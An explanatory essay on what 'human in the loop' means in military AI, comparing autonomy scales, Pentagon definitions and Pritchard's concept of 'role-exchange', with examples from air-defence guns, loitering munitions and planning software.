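# Autonomy, role-exchange and the "human in the loop" assumption in military AI

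## What does "human in the loop" mean?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, fly drones, draft plans and, in some weapons, pick out targets and fire at them. "Human in the loop" commonly means that a person keeps a direct role in such a process. "Human on the loop" means that a person supervises a machine that acts by itself, and "human out of the loop" (or "off the loop") means that no person can step in once the machine is running.

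Generals, legislators and technology companies tend to use "human in the loop" as a reassurance. In *The End of the Loop*, the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) recounts that the White House in 2024 barred executive agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. But people mean different things by the phrase, so the same weapon can have a human in the loop by one definition and not by another.

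### The loop and its steps

The idea has roots in control engineering. A closed-loop system measures the effect of its own action and corrects itself, as a thermostat does. A 1965 review of AI for NASA already distinguished control systems with a human in the loop from those without. Soldiers also know the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of decision-making that the American fighter pilot John Boyd devised. For example, a radar crew observes a trace, works out what it probably is (orienting), decides whether to shoot, acts, and then observes again to see what has changed.

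Commanders want to complete this cycle faster than the enemy does. *Artificial Intelligence and Operational Art* (Pritchard, 2019), a monograph by a US Army major then studying at the School of Advanced Military Studies, notes that this ambition is old but changes radically once AI can run the cycle faster than any human staff. The pressure to take people out of the loop comes largely from this push for speed.

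An attack involves many steps between the first radar trace and the explosion, which soldiers together call the kill chain. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) lists them: acquiring a potential target, tracking it, identifying it, cueing it (bringing it to the attention of whoever chooses), selecting it for attack, ranking it against other targets, aiming, timing the shot, steering the munition and setting off the warhead. A machine can take over any one of these without the rest. For example, a homing missile steers itself towards an aircraft that a pilot chose. Scharre and Horowitz therefore regard it as meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. A claim that a human is in the loop should also name the task, since a person may control one step and have no part in the next.

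### One rocket, three arrangements

Suppose someone fires a rocket at an army base. A radar detects it, and a computer tracks it, predicts where it will land and works out how to intercept it. Up to this point the three arrangements look alike.

With a human in the loop, a missile-defence system recommends a response but launches no interceptor until an operator gives the command. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by the campaigning group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, described Israel's Iron Dome as such a system. Within a split second of detecting a threat, Iron Dome sent a recommended response to an operator, who had to decide immediately for the interception to work.

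With a human on the loop, the computer fires unless the operator stops it, so it will fire if the operator hesitates. Germany's Mantis, a gun system for defending bases in Afghanistan, seems to have worked like this. It could open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target about three kilometres away, and its makers saw the operator's job as monitoring. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether monitoring included the power to override. If the operator could only watch, Mantis belonged in the next category.

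When the human is out of the loop, the crew switches the system on and then cannot stop a shot. A landmine is the clearest example. Air defences are a poor one, because their crews usually sit beside them. Scharre and Horowitz add that the human is also out of the loop once a toaster is running. The label therefore doesn't measure how intelligent or dangerous a system is.

A weapon's label depends on how much control people have over it, as well as on what it can do by itself. The US Navy describes its Phalanx gun, first installed on a ship in 1980, as performing its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment. The gun could do all of this whether or not a sailor was able to stop it. A weapon's label can also change. South Korea's SGR-1, a sentry gun for the border with the North, could not fire without a human command when Human Rights Watch wrote about it,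 but an engineering journal reported that it also had an automatic mode. The label for a weapon with both modes depends on which one the crew has selected.

A human on the loop may also have little chance to intervene. The analyst Peter Singer estimated that operators of C-RAM, the land-based version of Phalanx, have half a second to overrule the machine. Human Rights Watch therefore uses the term "fully autonomous weapon" both for weapons with no human on the loop and for weapons whose human supervisor has too little influence to matter.

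### What does the person in the loop actually do?

In the rocket example, the person in the loop approves a shot. Human Rights Watch used the phrase in this sense in 2012, when it defined human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. This is probably what most people picture.

Pritchard defines "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" differently, without mentioning approval of a shot in either case. His human-in-the-loop model requires a person to set the machine's operating parameters and to issue new rules if the environment changes. His human-on-the-loop model lets the AI adjust the parameters of its mission while people keep general oversight.

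Pritchard credits this model to the 2016 *Summer Study on Autonomy* by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. The study does describe an arrangement in which, once a system is in the field, humans in the loop set the mission parameters and may keep refining the rules of engagement (the orders that tell forces when they may use force). Only humans may change the parameters or the rules. The machine might even continue to learn during the mission, provided it stays within its bounds.

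But the Board did not keep to this usage. Two pages later, a diagram shows the human in the loop confirming some of the machine's actions and denying others. On the following page, the Board equates in-the-loop control with an operator who selects specific targets and authorises the attack on them, which is close to Human Rights Watch's meaning. So a reader citing the Board could in good faith take either definition from it, and Pritchard took the less familiar one.

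The difference matters because a weapon can meet the Board's rule-setting definition without meeting the ordinary one. At the base described earlier, officers draw a zone around the perimeter, program the gun to fire at incoming objects above a certain speed, and turn it on. That night the gun shoots down nine rockets without anyone approving any of the shots, so no one was in the loop by Human Rights Watch's definition. The next morning the enemy switches to slow drones, which the gun will not fire at until an officer writes a new rule. Because officers set the gun's rules, a human was in the loop throughout by Pritchard's definition.

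Conversely, a system can keep a human in the loop in the ordinary sense and fail Pritchard's test. An example would be a gun whose software widens its own zone and adds drones to its own target list, but which still needs the operator's approval before every shot. The ordinary definition concerns control over each act, while Pritchard's concerns control over the rules that govern a series of acts, so a person can have either kind of control without the other.

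The philosopher Wood (2026) considers weapons that fight within targeting limits people set before launch, and that no one can guide or recall afterwards. He argues that such limits can amount to meaningful human control, a standard in the debate over how much influence people must keep over a weapon, but he still calls these weapons off-the-loop. Under Pritchard's wording, the same weapons could count as in-the-loop, as long as they cannot rewrite their own limits.

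Official reassurances use looser language. Kathleen Hicks, as US Deputy Secretary of Defense, said of autonomous weapons that "there is always a human responsible for the use of force". An article in War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, takes this to mean that people will make the final choices about force, keeping a human in the loop, but Hicks's statement mentions only responsibility. An officer can be responsible for a gun that fired nine times without anyone approving each shot, just as an owner is responsible for a dog. Human "involvement" can be understood just as broadly. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) illustrates it with designers who build a system, commanders who authorise its use and operators who monitor it, all of whom could be present without anyone approving an attack.

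DiNapoli points out that a person's place also depends on how the loop is defined. Adaptive cruise control, for example, adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop if the loop is the whole task of driving, but on the loop, watching, if it covers only speed and distance. The same ambiguity applies to the US Air Force's planned "loyal wingman" drones. A former Air Force Secretary compared the pilot who directs them to someone calling plays in American football, which leaves open whether the pilot is in the loop. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, considers a person who gives only the initial order to be out of the loop.

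DiNapoli concludes that the Pentagon should stop using the phrase "human in the loop" to evaluate AI. But specifying which action the person has to approve removes much of the confusion. Unless otherwise noted, the phrase is used below in its ordinary sense, meaning that the machine cannot carry out a given action until a person approves it. The action may be firing a shot, ordering a unit to move, or changing a plan.

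### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's formal definitions do not use the term "loop". The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Selecting a target means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack, and engaging it means attacking it. The 2012 version of this definition referred to a "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the word "human" had been removed. The change seems to make little difference, because the newer text defines an operator as a person.

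A semi-autonomous weapon system may engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The group must be a particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks, for example, and not just a model of tank. So a missile that an operator sends against one column of tanks is semi-autonomous, while a missile that searches a valley for any tank of a certain model and attacks what it finds is autonomous.

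Within these bounds, a semi-autonomous weapon may on its own find and track potential targets, rank the ones an operator has selected, time the shot and home in. "Fire and forget" missiles also count as semi-autonomous, including those whose seekers lock on to a target only after launch. With these, the crew relies on tactics to make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on.

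Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matched the Pentagon's categories to the "loop" terms. Semi-autonomous corresponds to a human in the loop, human-supervised autonomous (now "operator-supervised") to a human on the loop, and autonomous to a human out of the loop. The match is imperfect. The Pentagon's "autonomous" includes the supervised kind, so the word alone doesn't establish whether anyone can call off an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon may also act without a human command for each use of force, because an operator who selects a formation of twenty tanks makes one decision that may cover twenty strikes.

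Other governments and organisations may not share these definitions. Scharre and Horowitz found in 2015 that the Pentagon, the International Committee of the Red Cross and a UN special rapporteur used similar wording, but that no definition was universally accepted. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still reports no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

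DoDD 3000.09 is policy, which differs from both doctrine and law. Doctrine is what an army teaches about how to fight. Officers apply it with judgement and may depart from it when the situation demands. Policy is what a government or ministry orders its own people to do, and its leaders can rewrite it or grant exceptions. For example, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive some of the directive's requirements in cases of urgent military need, and the 2012 version did not apply to the Central Intelligence Agency. Law consists of treaties, binding custom among states and a country's own statutes, and a ministry cannot waive it at will. When someone says that a country "requires" a human in the loop, they could be referring to doctrine, policy or law.

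### Levels of war and grades of command

The operator at the screen approves a shot, while commanders and their staffs write the rules for a hundred guns. Armies have their own vocabulary for writing those rules.

The tactical level of war covers battles and single engagements, such as shooting down the rocket. Strategy concerns the goals of the war as a whole. The operational level lies between the two. At this level commanders plan campaigns, deciding, for example, which batteries should protect a port, and for how many weeks, so that an army can land there and threaten the enemy's capital. Pritchard, following Army doctrine, describes the skill involved, operational art, as arranging tactical actions in time, space and purpose to pursue strategic objectives.

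Under mission command, the US Army's theory of how leaders should direct subordinates, the leader states the intent and the subordinate chooses the method. A leader might order a battery commander to keep a port open to shipping until Friday and let the commander decide where to place the launchers. This requires trust, a shared understanding of the situation and some willingness to accept risk. Under centralised control, the opposite approach, headquarters decides the details. Pritchard compares giving a machine more autonomy to decentralising command in this way.

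Tactical control and operational control are two levels of authority over forces. An officer with tactical control directs units within a task that someone else has set, for instance by moving a battery to a particular hill to cover the harbour. An officer with operational control can also reorganise the forces and assign their tasks, for instance by splitting the battery and sending half of it inland on a new mission. Pritchard borrows both terms to describe how much of a commander's authority a machine might hold.

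## How do militaries describe how much a machine may decide alone?

Much of what armed forces write about machine autonomy goes back to a study of underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators control vehicles that search for objects on the seabed and recover them. To describe how an operator and a computer could share a decision, they drew up a scale of ten levels. Later writers mostly use a reworded version from 2000, which runs roughly like this:

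1. The person makes every decision and takes every action without help.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
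9. It acts, and its program determines whether to inform the person.
10. It decides everything and acts, ignoring the person.

Levels 2 to 5 all have a human in the loop, but the person's job differs at each. At level 2, an air-defence officer sees every possible response to a rocket and has to compare them. At level 5, the officer sees one response and presses a button to approve it. Level 6 puts the human on the loop. At levels 7 to 9, the computer's authority to act stays the same and only the reporting differs. Reporting matters for a gun that fires many times, because a crew that learns of a mistaken shot can prevent the next one.

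A gun whose crew has half a second to overrule it is formally at level 6 but operates close to level 7. Scharre and Horowitz acknowledge that the crews of supervised air defences may be too slow to stop a wrong engagement, though they can shut the system down afterwards.

### Rating four functions separately

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) reworded the levels and offered a finer scheme that separates four functions a machine may perform: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. A designer rates each function from low to high, using the ten levels mainly for the deciding function.

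The scheme is meant to help designers choose what to automate and how far. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that automation changes what people do and doesn't simply replace them. Designers should therefore also consider how each setting affects the operator's workload and understanding of the situation, and whether the operator will become complacent or lose the skill to take over.

The human-factors researcher Schraagen explains in *Bounded Autonomy* that naval guns such as Phalanx and Goalkeeper fire at whatever fits a profile, for example a range of speeds and angles of approach. Operators set the upper and lower limits. These guns, developed in the 1970s, use no AI.

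Now compare an imaginary AI program that goes through drone video and intercepted signals, marks vehicles that look like missile launchers, and recommends which ones to strike. An officer makes the decision and an aircrew carries out the attack. Rough ratings for the two systems might be:

| Function | Naval gun in automatic mode | Target-recommendation program |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: its own radar searches for threats | High: it collects video and signals from many sensors |
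| Analysing it | High but simple: it compares speed and angle with set limits | High and complex: it classifies vehicles and ranks them |
| Deciding | Level 6 or 7: it fires unless the crew stops it | Level 3 or 4: it proposes a few targets, or one |
| Acting | High: it aims and fires | Low: people carry out the strike |

The program does more interpreting than the gun, but a single number for each system would probably hide this. It would probably come from the "deciding" row, where the gun gets a 6 and the program a 4. If the program mistakes a fuel lorry for a launcher, the officer sees a marked vehicle with a high score, and may have neither the time nor the footage to discover the mistake. The gun doesn't identify objects, so its errors are cruder. Schraagen notes that it will also destroy a friendly target that fits the profile. Averaging the four ratings would also mislead, because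 it would put the program near the middle of the scale, although two of its functions are near the top and one is at the bottom.

Fighter pilots already work with a similar division of labour. Scharre and Horowitz explain that when a pilot fires at an aircraft beyond visual range, a computer has identified the potential target, typically from radar, and the pilot has no picture of it. The pilot considers this alongside the other aircraft's altitude, speed and identification signals, then decides whether to shoot, with much of the evidence coming from a machine.

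The four functions follow a standard account of how the human mind processes information, but operators of complex systems don't always behave as that account predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, describe a "frustrating discrepancy" between what such models predict and what happens in real life. The table is therefore better evidence of who does which job than of how carefully the officer will check the program's work.

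### Three meanings of "autonomy"

In 2015, Scharre and Horowitz found that people use "autonomy" for three separate things: the command relationship between person and machine, which the loop labels describe; the machine's complexity; and the type of decision it takes over. To describe complexity, writers often call a machine "automatic" if it responds mechanically, like a tripwire, and "automated" if it follows more elaborate rules. Some keep "autonomous" for machines that learn or direct themselves in ways no one could predict from their code. The boundaries between these words are unclear, and people may disagree about which one fits a given machine.

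The three dimensions vary independently. The naval gun is fairly simple, yet it can destroy an aircraft without human approval. The target-recommendation program is far more complex but has less authority. The type of decision also reflects how much is at stake, which the four functions leave out. A program that recommends which lorries to service could have the same ratings on all four functions as one that recommends which lorries to bomb.

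The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank where Scharre worked, took this scheme to diplomats the same year in a *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015).

### Why the Defense Science Board rejected levels

By then, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had recommended abandoning levels of autonomy. The task force behind its report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of such levels.

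One complaint was that a machine doesn't stay at a single level. A mission consists of many functions, often running at the same time, and the person and computer can divide the work differently in each. For example, a surveillance drone might take off by itself and follow a planned route while an operator points its camera and an analyst studies the pictures. If the radio link fails, the drone flies home by itself. It would need several ratings at once, and some would change during the flight.

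The task force also thought that the armed services had misunderstood the purpose of the ten levels. The levels gave researchers a vocabulary for describing how a person and a machine were sharing the work at a given time, but planners had treated them as successive milestones for engineers. According to the Board, this focused attention on the machine rather than on the machine and operator together. The resulting designs coped badly with conditions their designers had not foreseen, and the services had to add staff to fill the gaps. Engineers also neglected the displays that would show whether the machine was following the mission's priorities, and without them operators had little reason to trust it.

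The Defense Science Board believed that the military services used too little autonomy, and that talk of levels of autonomy fed fears of machines beyond anyone's control. It wanted commanders to understand that people supervise every system to some degree, and that a machine is no more "fully autonomous" than a soldier is. In a later summer study, the Board urged the Pentagon to speed up its use of autonomy immediately.

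In place of levels, the task force proposed that designers ask three questions about each system: whose work each function supports, from the vehicle's operator up to the mission commander; how the division of labour changes during a mission; and what the wider system loses in exchange for each gain. Pentagon researchers took up the proposal. Bornstein's *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (2015) presented the Board's definition of autonomy and its three-part framework to a defence industry conference. But the levels survived, and Pritchard reprinted a table of them in 2019.

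Pritchard replies to the Board's advice in a footnote. He says it makes sense for developers, but that commanders still have a use for a spectrum of autonomy, because someone planning a campaign needs a simple idea that people can grasp quickly and can't get lost in the details of software. He cites James Rosenau, an international-relations scholar who advised theorists to tolerate ambiguity and sacrifice detail for broad observations.

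This answers only part of the objection, because the Board was worried about commanders as well as developers. It thought levels encouraged an "us versus the computer" attitude among commanders, and it intended its own framework partly for them. Pritchard's scale differs somewhat from the levels the Board criticized. He prefers a continuous spectrum to fixed steps, and the Board itself described autonomy as a continuum. He also lets the setting vary between phases of an operation and between units. But his scale still doesn't distinguish between functions, so a commander who hears that a missile battery has "high autonomy" must still ask whether this covers finding targets, firing at them, or both.

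### Autonomy as delegated authority

The Pentagon's 2018 roadmap for unmanned systems defined autonomy as a system's ability to develop and choose between courses of action based on the information it has. Pritchard treats autonomy as the authority to decide and act. A machine can have the ability without the authority, as when a crew leaves a sentry gun in manual mode even though it could fire by itself. A commander can also give a machine authority that it lacks the ability to use well.

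This is why Pritchard can liken a more autonomous machine to a decentralised command. He takes the Army's old guidance on when to centralise or decentralise control, and suggests replacing "centralised" with "lower autonomy" and "decentralised" with "higher autonomy". In his account, centralised control is slow to adapt and leads people to try to avoid every error by micromanaging. A machine with more freedom can act faster than people can think and is more likely to find new solutions. Commanders will tend to keep decisions for themselves if they worry more about risk than about tempo (the speed and rhythm of operations relative to the enemy's), and to delegate if they value tempo more.

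In *Autonomy and the Future Force*, the Royal Air Force pilot Massie (2016) had already made a similar comparison. Massie starts from another of the Board's definitions, in which autonomy results from delegating a decision to an entity authorized to act within specific boundaries. Under mission command, a subordinate who approaches such a boundary asks a superior for guidance, and Massie applies the same logic to machines. For example, an aircraft's fuel system can balance the fuel between its tanks by itself but leave an unusual fault to the crew. In Massie's account, a remotely piloted Reaper drone has no authority because it only responds to its pilot's inputs, while a firewall has a great deal because no one supervises each of its decisions.

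### How a machine differs from a subordinate

The battery commander described earlier has orders to keep a port open to shipping until Friday. If the enemy stopped firing rockets on Wednesday and started laying mines in the harbour, the commander would realise that shooting down rockets would no longer keep the port open, and would ask for minesweepers. A gun whose orders were entered as limits on speed and angle would remain set to shoot down rockets.

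In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) judged that AI systems could not yet interpret intent accurately or weigh the moral significance of consequences. Language models can already infer much from a loosely worded request, so the gap may well narrow, but Pritchard does not rely on that happening. In the arrangement he expects to become most common, the AI carries out a human plan "below the threshold of interpreting intent". This is some way short of mission command, which depends on subordinates understanding the purpose of their orders.

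Massie's rule about reporting upward also works only if the machine can detect that it has reached a limit. If a friendly aircraft fits a naval gun's target profile, the gun is still well within its limits and the rule doesn't trigger a report, whereas a human officer might hesitate because something looked odd.

A subordinate can also answer for a decision. The army can question an officer or put the officer on trial, but it can't do either to a machine. When a general delegates a decision to a colonel, both may have to explain the result, but an officer who delegates one to a machine keeps all of the responsibility. Annett and Giordano insist that people's responsibility runs from setting up the system before the mission to reviewing it afterwards.

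The comparison between machines and human subordinates is perhaps weakest on when to delegate. Massie concludes from fifteen years of recent operations that armies often decentralise when events are confused and fast-moving, because the people on the spot know more than headquarters. But under Massie's framework, machines need more supervision in new and unpredictable surroundings, because people can trust their decisions less there. A commander who applied the human rule to machines would therefore, at least at first, give them the most authority where they are least reliable. Massie can see commanders delegating to a Patriot air-defence battery in a cleared free-fire area, but expects people to hold the advantage close to an adversary who reacts. Trust in machines may grow with experience, as it does between a flying instructor and a student.

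Armies may want autonomy most in those same places. *What, Why and When?* (Rickli, Mantellassi and Ladetto, 2024) lists the advantages that armed forces expect from autonomy, starting with drones that survive where the enemy has cut their communications. It also describes AI-enabled systems as still relatively brittle, prone to surprising failures and vulnerable to deception, especially in war.

### Bounded autonomy

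Some researchers judge a machine's autonomy only in relation to its environment. David Kaber, another human-factors researcher, sets three conditions: the machine must be able to keep functioning in its environment, perform without help, and define its own goals and strategy. He found no systems that met all three outside known, static environments. Schraagen applies these conditions to the naval guns. They can keep functioning at sea and work without help, but they don't set their own goals, so they are not autonomous in Kaber's sense. They do easily meet the Pentagon's looser definition of an autonomous weapon.

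Schraagen objects that a strict definition leaves out every current weapon, however lethal. The machines it would cover might learn and change their own rules, and commanders would probably refuse to use them because no one could predict what they would do. He proposes the term "bounded autonomy", after the economist Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality". Simon argued that people reason about a simplified picture of the world because their knowledge and attention are limited. In the same way, a weapon acts by itself only in relation to a simplified model of its surroundings. The Board had also drawn on Simon in 2012, when it wrote that a robot's information, computing time and algorithms limit what it can do.

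A machine's model of a threat may fit one place and not another. On the open sea, "fast and heading for the ship" may describe a missile well, but near a friendly airbase it could also describe a jet coming in to land. The same permission to fire, with the same software, could be sensible at sea and reckless near the airbase.

Schraagen also distinguishes "platform autonomy", what a weapon does by itself, from "mission autonomy", what it should do and within what constraints. People, often hundreds of them, decide the mission. He concludes that a loitering munition is not different in kind from a guided missile. Israel's Harpy, for example, flies a search pattern over a wide area until it finds an enemy radar, then dives into it. Schraagen grants that the Harpy's bounds are wider than a missile's, but people set the target parameters for both.

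Scharre and Horowitz distinguish guided missiles, whose operators choose a particular target, from the Harpy, whose operators know only what type of target it will attack. This difference seems important because a programmer can specify what signals a radar emits but can't know whether the radar the Harpy finds will be next to a hospital. Every weapon has some bounds, so a commander learns little from hearing that its autonomy is "bounded" without also learning how wide those bounds are.

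Annett and Giordano argued in 2025 that a system with an autonomous function is not necessarily autonomous as a whole. A drone that lands by itself may still need a pilot's command to fire. They want anyone who calls an AI system "autonomous" to specify which functions are autonomous, within what limits, and how those limits will work in operations. They would allow more freedom to systems that gather and classify intelligence, and require immediate human evaluation and approval for designating and engaging targets. This is a reasonable order of priorities, but the target-recommendation program does not fit neatly into either category. Classifying a lorry as a missile launcher is intelligence work, but it may also largely determine whether the lorry is attacked.

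## What is role-exchange?

Role-exchange is Pritchard's term for the extent to which AI operates within the "operations and design process", which is roughly how the Army makes sense of a situation, plans a response, carries it out and assesses the results. He treats it as a separate dimension from autonomy, which is how freely a machine may act without human approval. A gun that defends a base and a program that runs the defence of a whole coast could be equally autonomous, but the program has a higher degree of role-exchange because it does far more of the work of a commander and staff.

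Pritchard's examples at the tactical level are drones that take over dangerous, difficult or monotonous tasks, with fairly local effects. In a larger headquarters, AI might draw up schedules and reduce the staff's work on targeting. He thinks combinations of AI systems could eventually replace entire staff sections and fighting organisations.

### From tactical to operational control

Pritchard's scale runs from tactical control at the low end to operational control at the high end. Suppose an AI takes over from the officer who has to keep a port open until Friday. With tactical control, it works within a plan that people wrote, for example by choosing which battery fires at which rocket. With operational control, if the enemy started mining the harbour, the AI could send half the batteries to protect minesweepers and reschedule the landing that the port was meant to support.

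At the top of the scale, Pritchard's AI can redesign missions as well as operations and forces. This is more authority than operational control gives a human officer, whose mission is still set by superiors. An AI that could decide the port no longer mattered would have some of the authority of the general who ordered the port's defence.

Pritchard expects the speed of decision-making to be the main influence on how much role-exchange commanders accept. They gain speed but risk miscalculation. An AI that doesn't understand what would make an enemy give up might do enough damage to provoke a much larger war.

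He also suggests that commanders may need to raise both autonomy and role-exchange when jamming or the loss of a headquarters cuts communications. More autonomy would obviously help, since a battery that has to ask permission can't fire if no one answers. The case for role-exchange seems weaker, because a battery that can't reach headquarters also lacks most of what headquarters knows and so is poorly placed to redesign a campaign.

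### Deductive and inductive planning

One of Pritchard's diagrams describes the two ends of the scale by their style of reasoning. The low end has deductive reasoning and the military decision-making process (MDMP), which a US Army staff follows after receiving a mission. The staff analyses the mission, develops several courses of action, compares them, and writes orders for the one the commander picks. Deduction draws particular conclusions from general premises, which here come from the mission and the higher headquarters' plan.

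Inductive reasoning and design are at the high end, and the Army uses them when no one has settled what the problem is. Planners study particular events to build a general account of what is happening and what might change it. At the port, asking how four batteries can best stop the rockets would be deductive, while asking why the enemy has stopped firing them would be inductive.

The labels fit loosely. A staff has to invent its courses of action and can't simply deduce them. Machine-learning systems reason inductively whenever they generalise from examples, even if they only recognise lorries. The two ends probably differ in who frames the problem, the people or the machine.

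### The trade-space model

Pritchard connects role-exchange to a model from the Defense Science Board's 2012 report. The Board compared autonomy to a balloon. More autonomy can expand what a system can do, but designers who neglect any of five trade-offs may burst the balloon.

| Trade space | What designers must balance | Possible gain | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Best performance in expected conditions against resilience in unexpected ones | More precise results in familiar situations | Brittleness |
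| Plans | Efficiency against thoroughness | Better use of computing power | The system sticks to a plan that no longer fits |
| Impact | Central against distributed decisions | Actions suited to each level of command | High costs of coordination |
| Perspectives | Local against wide views | Detail that suits the area of interest | Too much data and slower decisions |
| Responsibility | Short-term against long-term goals | Trust, because the handling of risk suits the mission | Cooperation breaks down |

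The Predator drone illustrates the trade between local and wide views. It collected so much data that the number of analysts needed to sort through it grew by 30 per cent, yet only 5 per cent of the data reached soldiers on foot.

Pritchard calls the model profound because it shows how commanders trade risk against reward when they decide how widely to use AI and at which level of command. But the model doesn't measure role-exchange, since the same five trade-offs apply to a drone that only lands itself.

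The Board's question about whose work each function supports comes closer to what role-exchange measures. A vehicle operator steers and points the sensors, a section leader plans the mission and coordinates several vehicles, and a mission commander interprets the whole situation and prepares for contingencies. Bornstein's 2015 briefing summarised this part as "scope of control". Pritchard may have mixed up the two parts. He credits his "Trade-spaces" diagram to a page where the Board printed its diagram of functions by level of command.

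### How role-exchange differs from autonomy

The Harpy attacks a radar without human approval. But people decide beforehand which area it will search, when it will launch, and what the rest of the force will do once the radars are destroyed. It carries out the strike on its own but does none of the planning, so it combines high autonomy with very low role-exchange.

Suppose a planning program designs a three-week air campaign. It chooses which airfields to attack first, moves two squadrons to another base and delays a landing by four days to wait for better weather. It drafts every order, but no one may act on an order until a general signs it. The program has little autonomy because a human is in the loop for each order, but its role-exchange is very high because the general is signing parts of a campaign that the program designed.

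The program's autonomy and the scope of its job can change independently, so Pritchard can combine them into four arrangements. If the general lets the program issue orders without a signature, it gains autonomy while doing the same job. If it instead takes on supply planning in addition to its current work, but still needs a signature for everything, only its job has grown.

Some recent American projects are easier to describe if autonomy and role-exchange are considered separately. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, covered software that does part of the staff's work of finding options. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reported that a US Army task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of AI agents, including network analysts. Cyber Protection Teams defend military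 networks. Filling every post with an agent would be a large step in role-exchange, but it would leave open whether the agents could disconnect a server without asking.

### Problems with the definition

Pritchard uses "human in the loop" and "human on the loop" on both the autonomy scale and the role-exchange scale. On the role-exchange scale, a human in the loop means the AI has something like tactical control, and a human on the loop means it is moving towards operational control. The campaign program would then have a human in the loop on the autonomy scale, because a general signs every order, but a human on the loop on the role-exchange scale, because the program designed the campaign. If an officer says only that a human is in the loop, a reader of Pritchard can't tell which scale the officer means.

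Autonomy and role-exchange overlap in substance as well as in their labels. Pritchard treats an AI's freedom to adjust its mission's parameters as a mark of higher autonomy, but adjusting them is a kind of replanning, which is a matter of role-exchange. The two dimensions are therefore easier to distinguish if "in the loop" has its ordinary meaning, that a human approves each action.

His inconsistent use of "span of control" adds to the confusion. Early in the monograph, role-exchange describes the span of control that AI has over systems and formations. In the conclusion, autonomy represents the span of control, and role-exchange represents the "scale". Armies normally use "span of control" to mean the number of subordinates one commander can direct, which fits his earlier usage better.

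A harder problem is that role-exchange combines how many forces a machine directs, which planning steps it performs and whether it may change the goal. Pritchard's definition doesn't determine whether role-exchange is higher for an AI that schedules fuel deliveries for an entire theatre of war or for one that may rewrite the mission of a single platoon. The fuel scheduler has far greater reach, but the platoon's AI has more control over its forces' goal.

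One remedy is to assign each decision separately to people, machines or both. In *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams*, the retired US Air Force general Hinote (2024) did this for ten decisions, presenting his assignments as hypotheses and expecting some to be wrong. People would decide whether to go to war, set the rules for lethal force, choose whether to disengage early, and recognise when an algorithm was misbehaving. Machines would identify targets and match weapons to them, subject to a human veto. Machines would also recognise changes in the situation and suggest new strategies. People and machines would share the choice of strategy and any decision to adopt a new one.

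Hinote separates suggesting a strategy from adopting it, much as Pritchard separates role-exchange from autonomy. But an officer can learn from Hinote's list which decisions the machine may make, and the term "high role-exchange" is not that specific.

### Do the roles actually change places?

In an exchange, each side gives something up and gets something back. Pritchard's scale measures only how much of the command work a machine has taken on. The score is the same whether the commander then takes on the machine's old job, gets a new one or does nothing.

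Hinote changes the human role, but humans and machines do not exchange roles in his proposal. He wants people "inside the loop", trained to notice when an algorithm departs from the commander's intent and to correct it while it goes on fighting. He considers a return to human-only command unacceptable in such cases because it would slow operations down too much.

Robotics researchers use the idea more strictly. *Safe Human-Robot Collaborative Transportation via Trust-Driven Role Adaptation* (2022) cites a 2010 symposium paper with "role exchange" in its title. When a person and a robot carry a table together, for example, one can lead and the other follow. Researchers have traditionally fixed these roles, according to *A Sensorimotor Reinforcement Learning Framework for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2016), usually with the person leading. With role switching, the leader and follower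 can trade places partway through the task, which is an exchange in the full sense. The Defense Science Board described something similar when it wrote that people and computers would "interchange initiative and roles" during a mission. Pritchard cites that page and may have taken his term from it.

Factories long used a fixed division of work, giving people the tasks that needed judgement or creativity and robots the tasks that were repetitive, precise or dangerous. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) explains that newer methods reassign tasks as conditions change.

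*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch et al., 2023), from the Dutch research institute TNO, applies this dynamic division of tasks to the military. In one example, a drone surveys an area by itself at low altitude until civilians appear, when a person takes over and weighs a thorough search against the civilians' privacy. Alternatively, the person can rule out low flight over civilians before take-off, in which case no handover takes place.

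Even with the handover, the exchange goes only one way. The person takes over the drone's task, but never the reverse, because van Diggelen and colleagues want people to make every moral decision. They also warn that people need time and information to take over. If a self-driving car suddenly returns control in a difficult situation, the driver gets blamed for the car's bad design.

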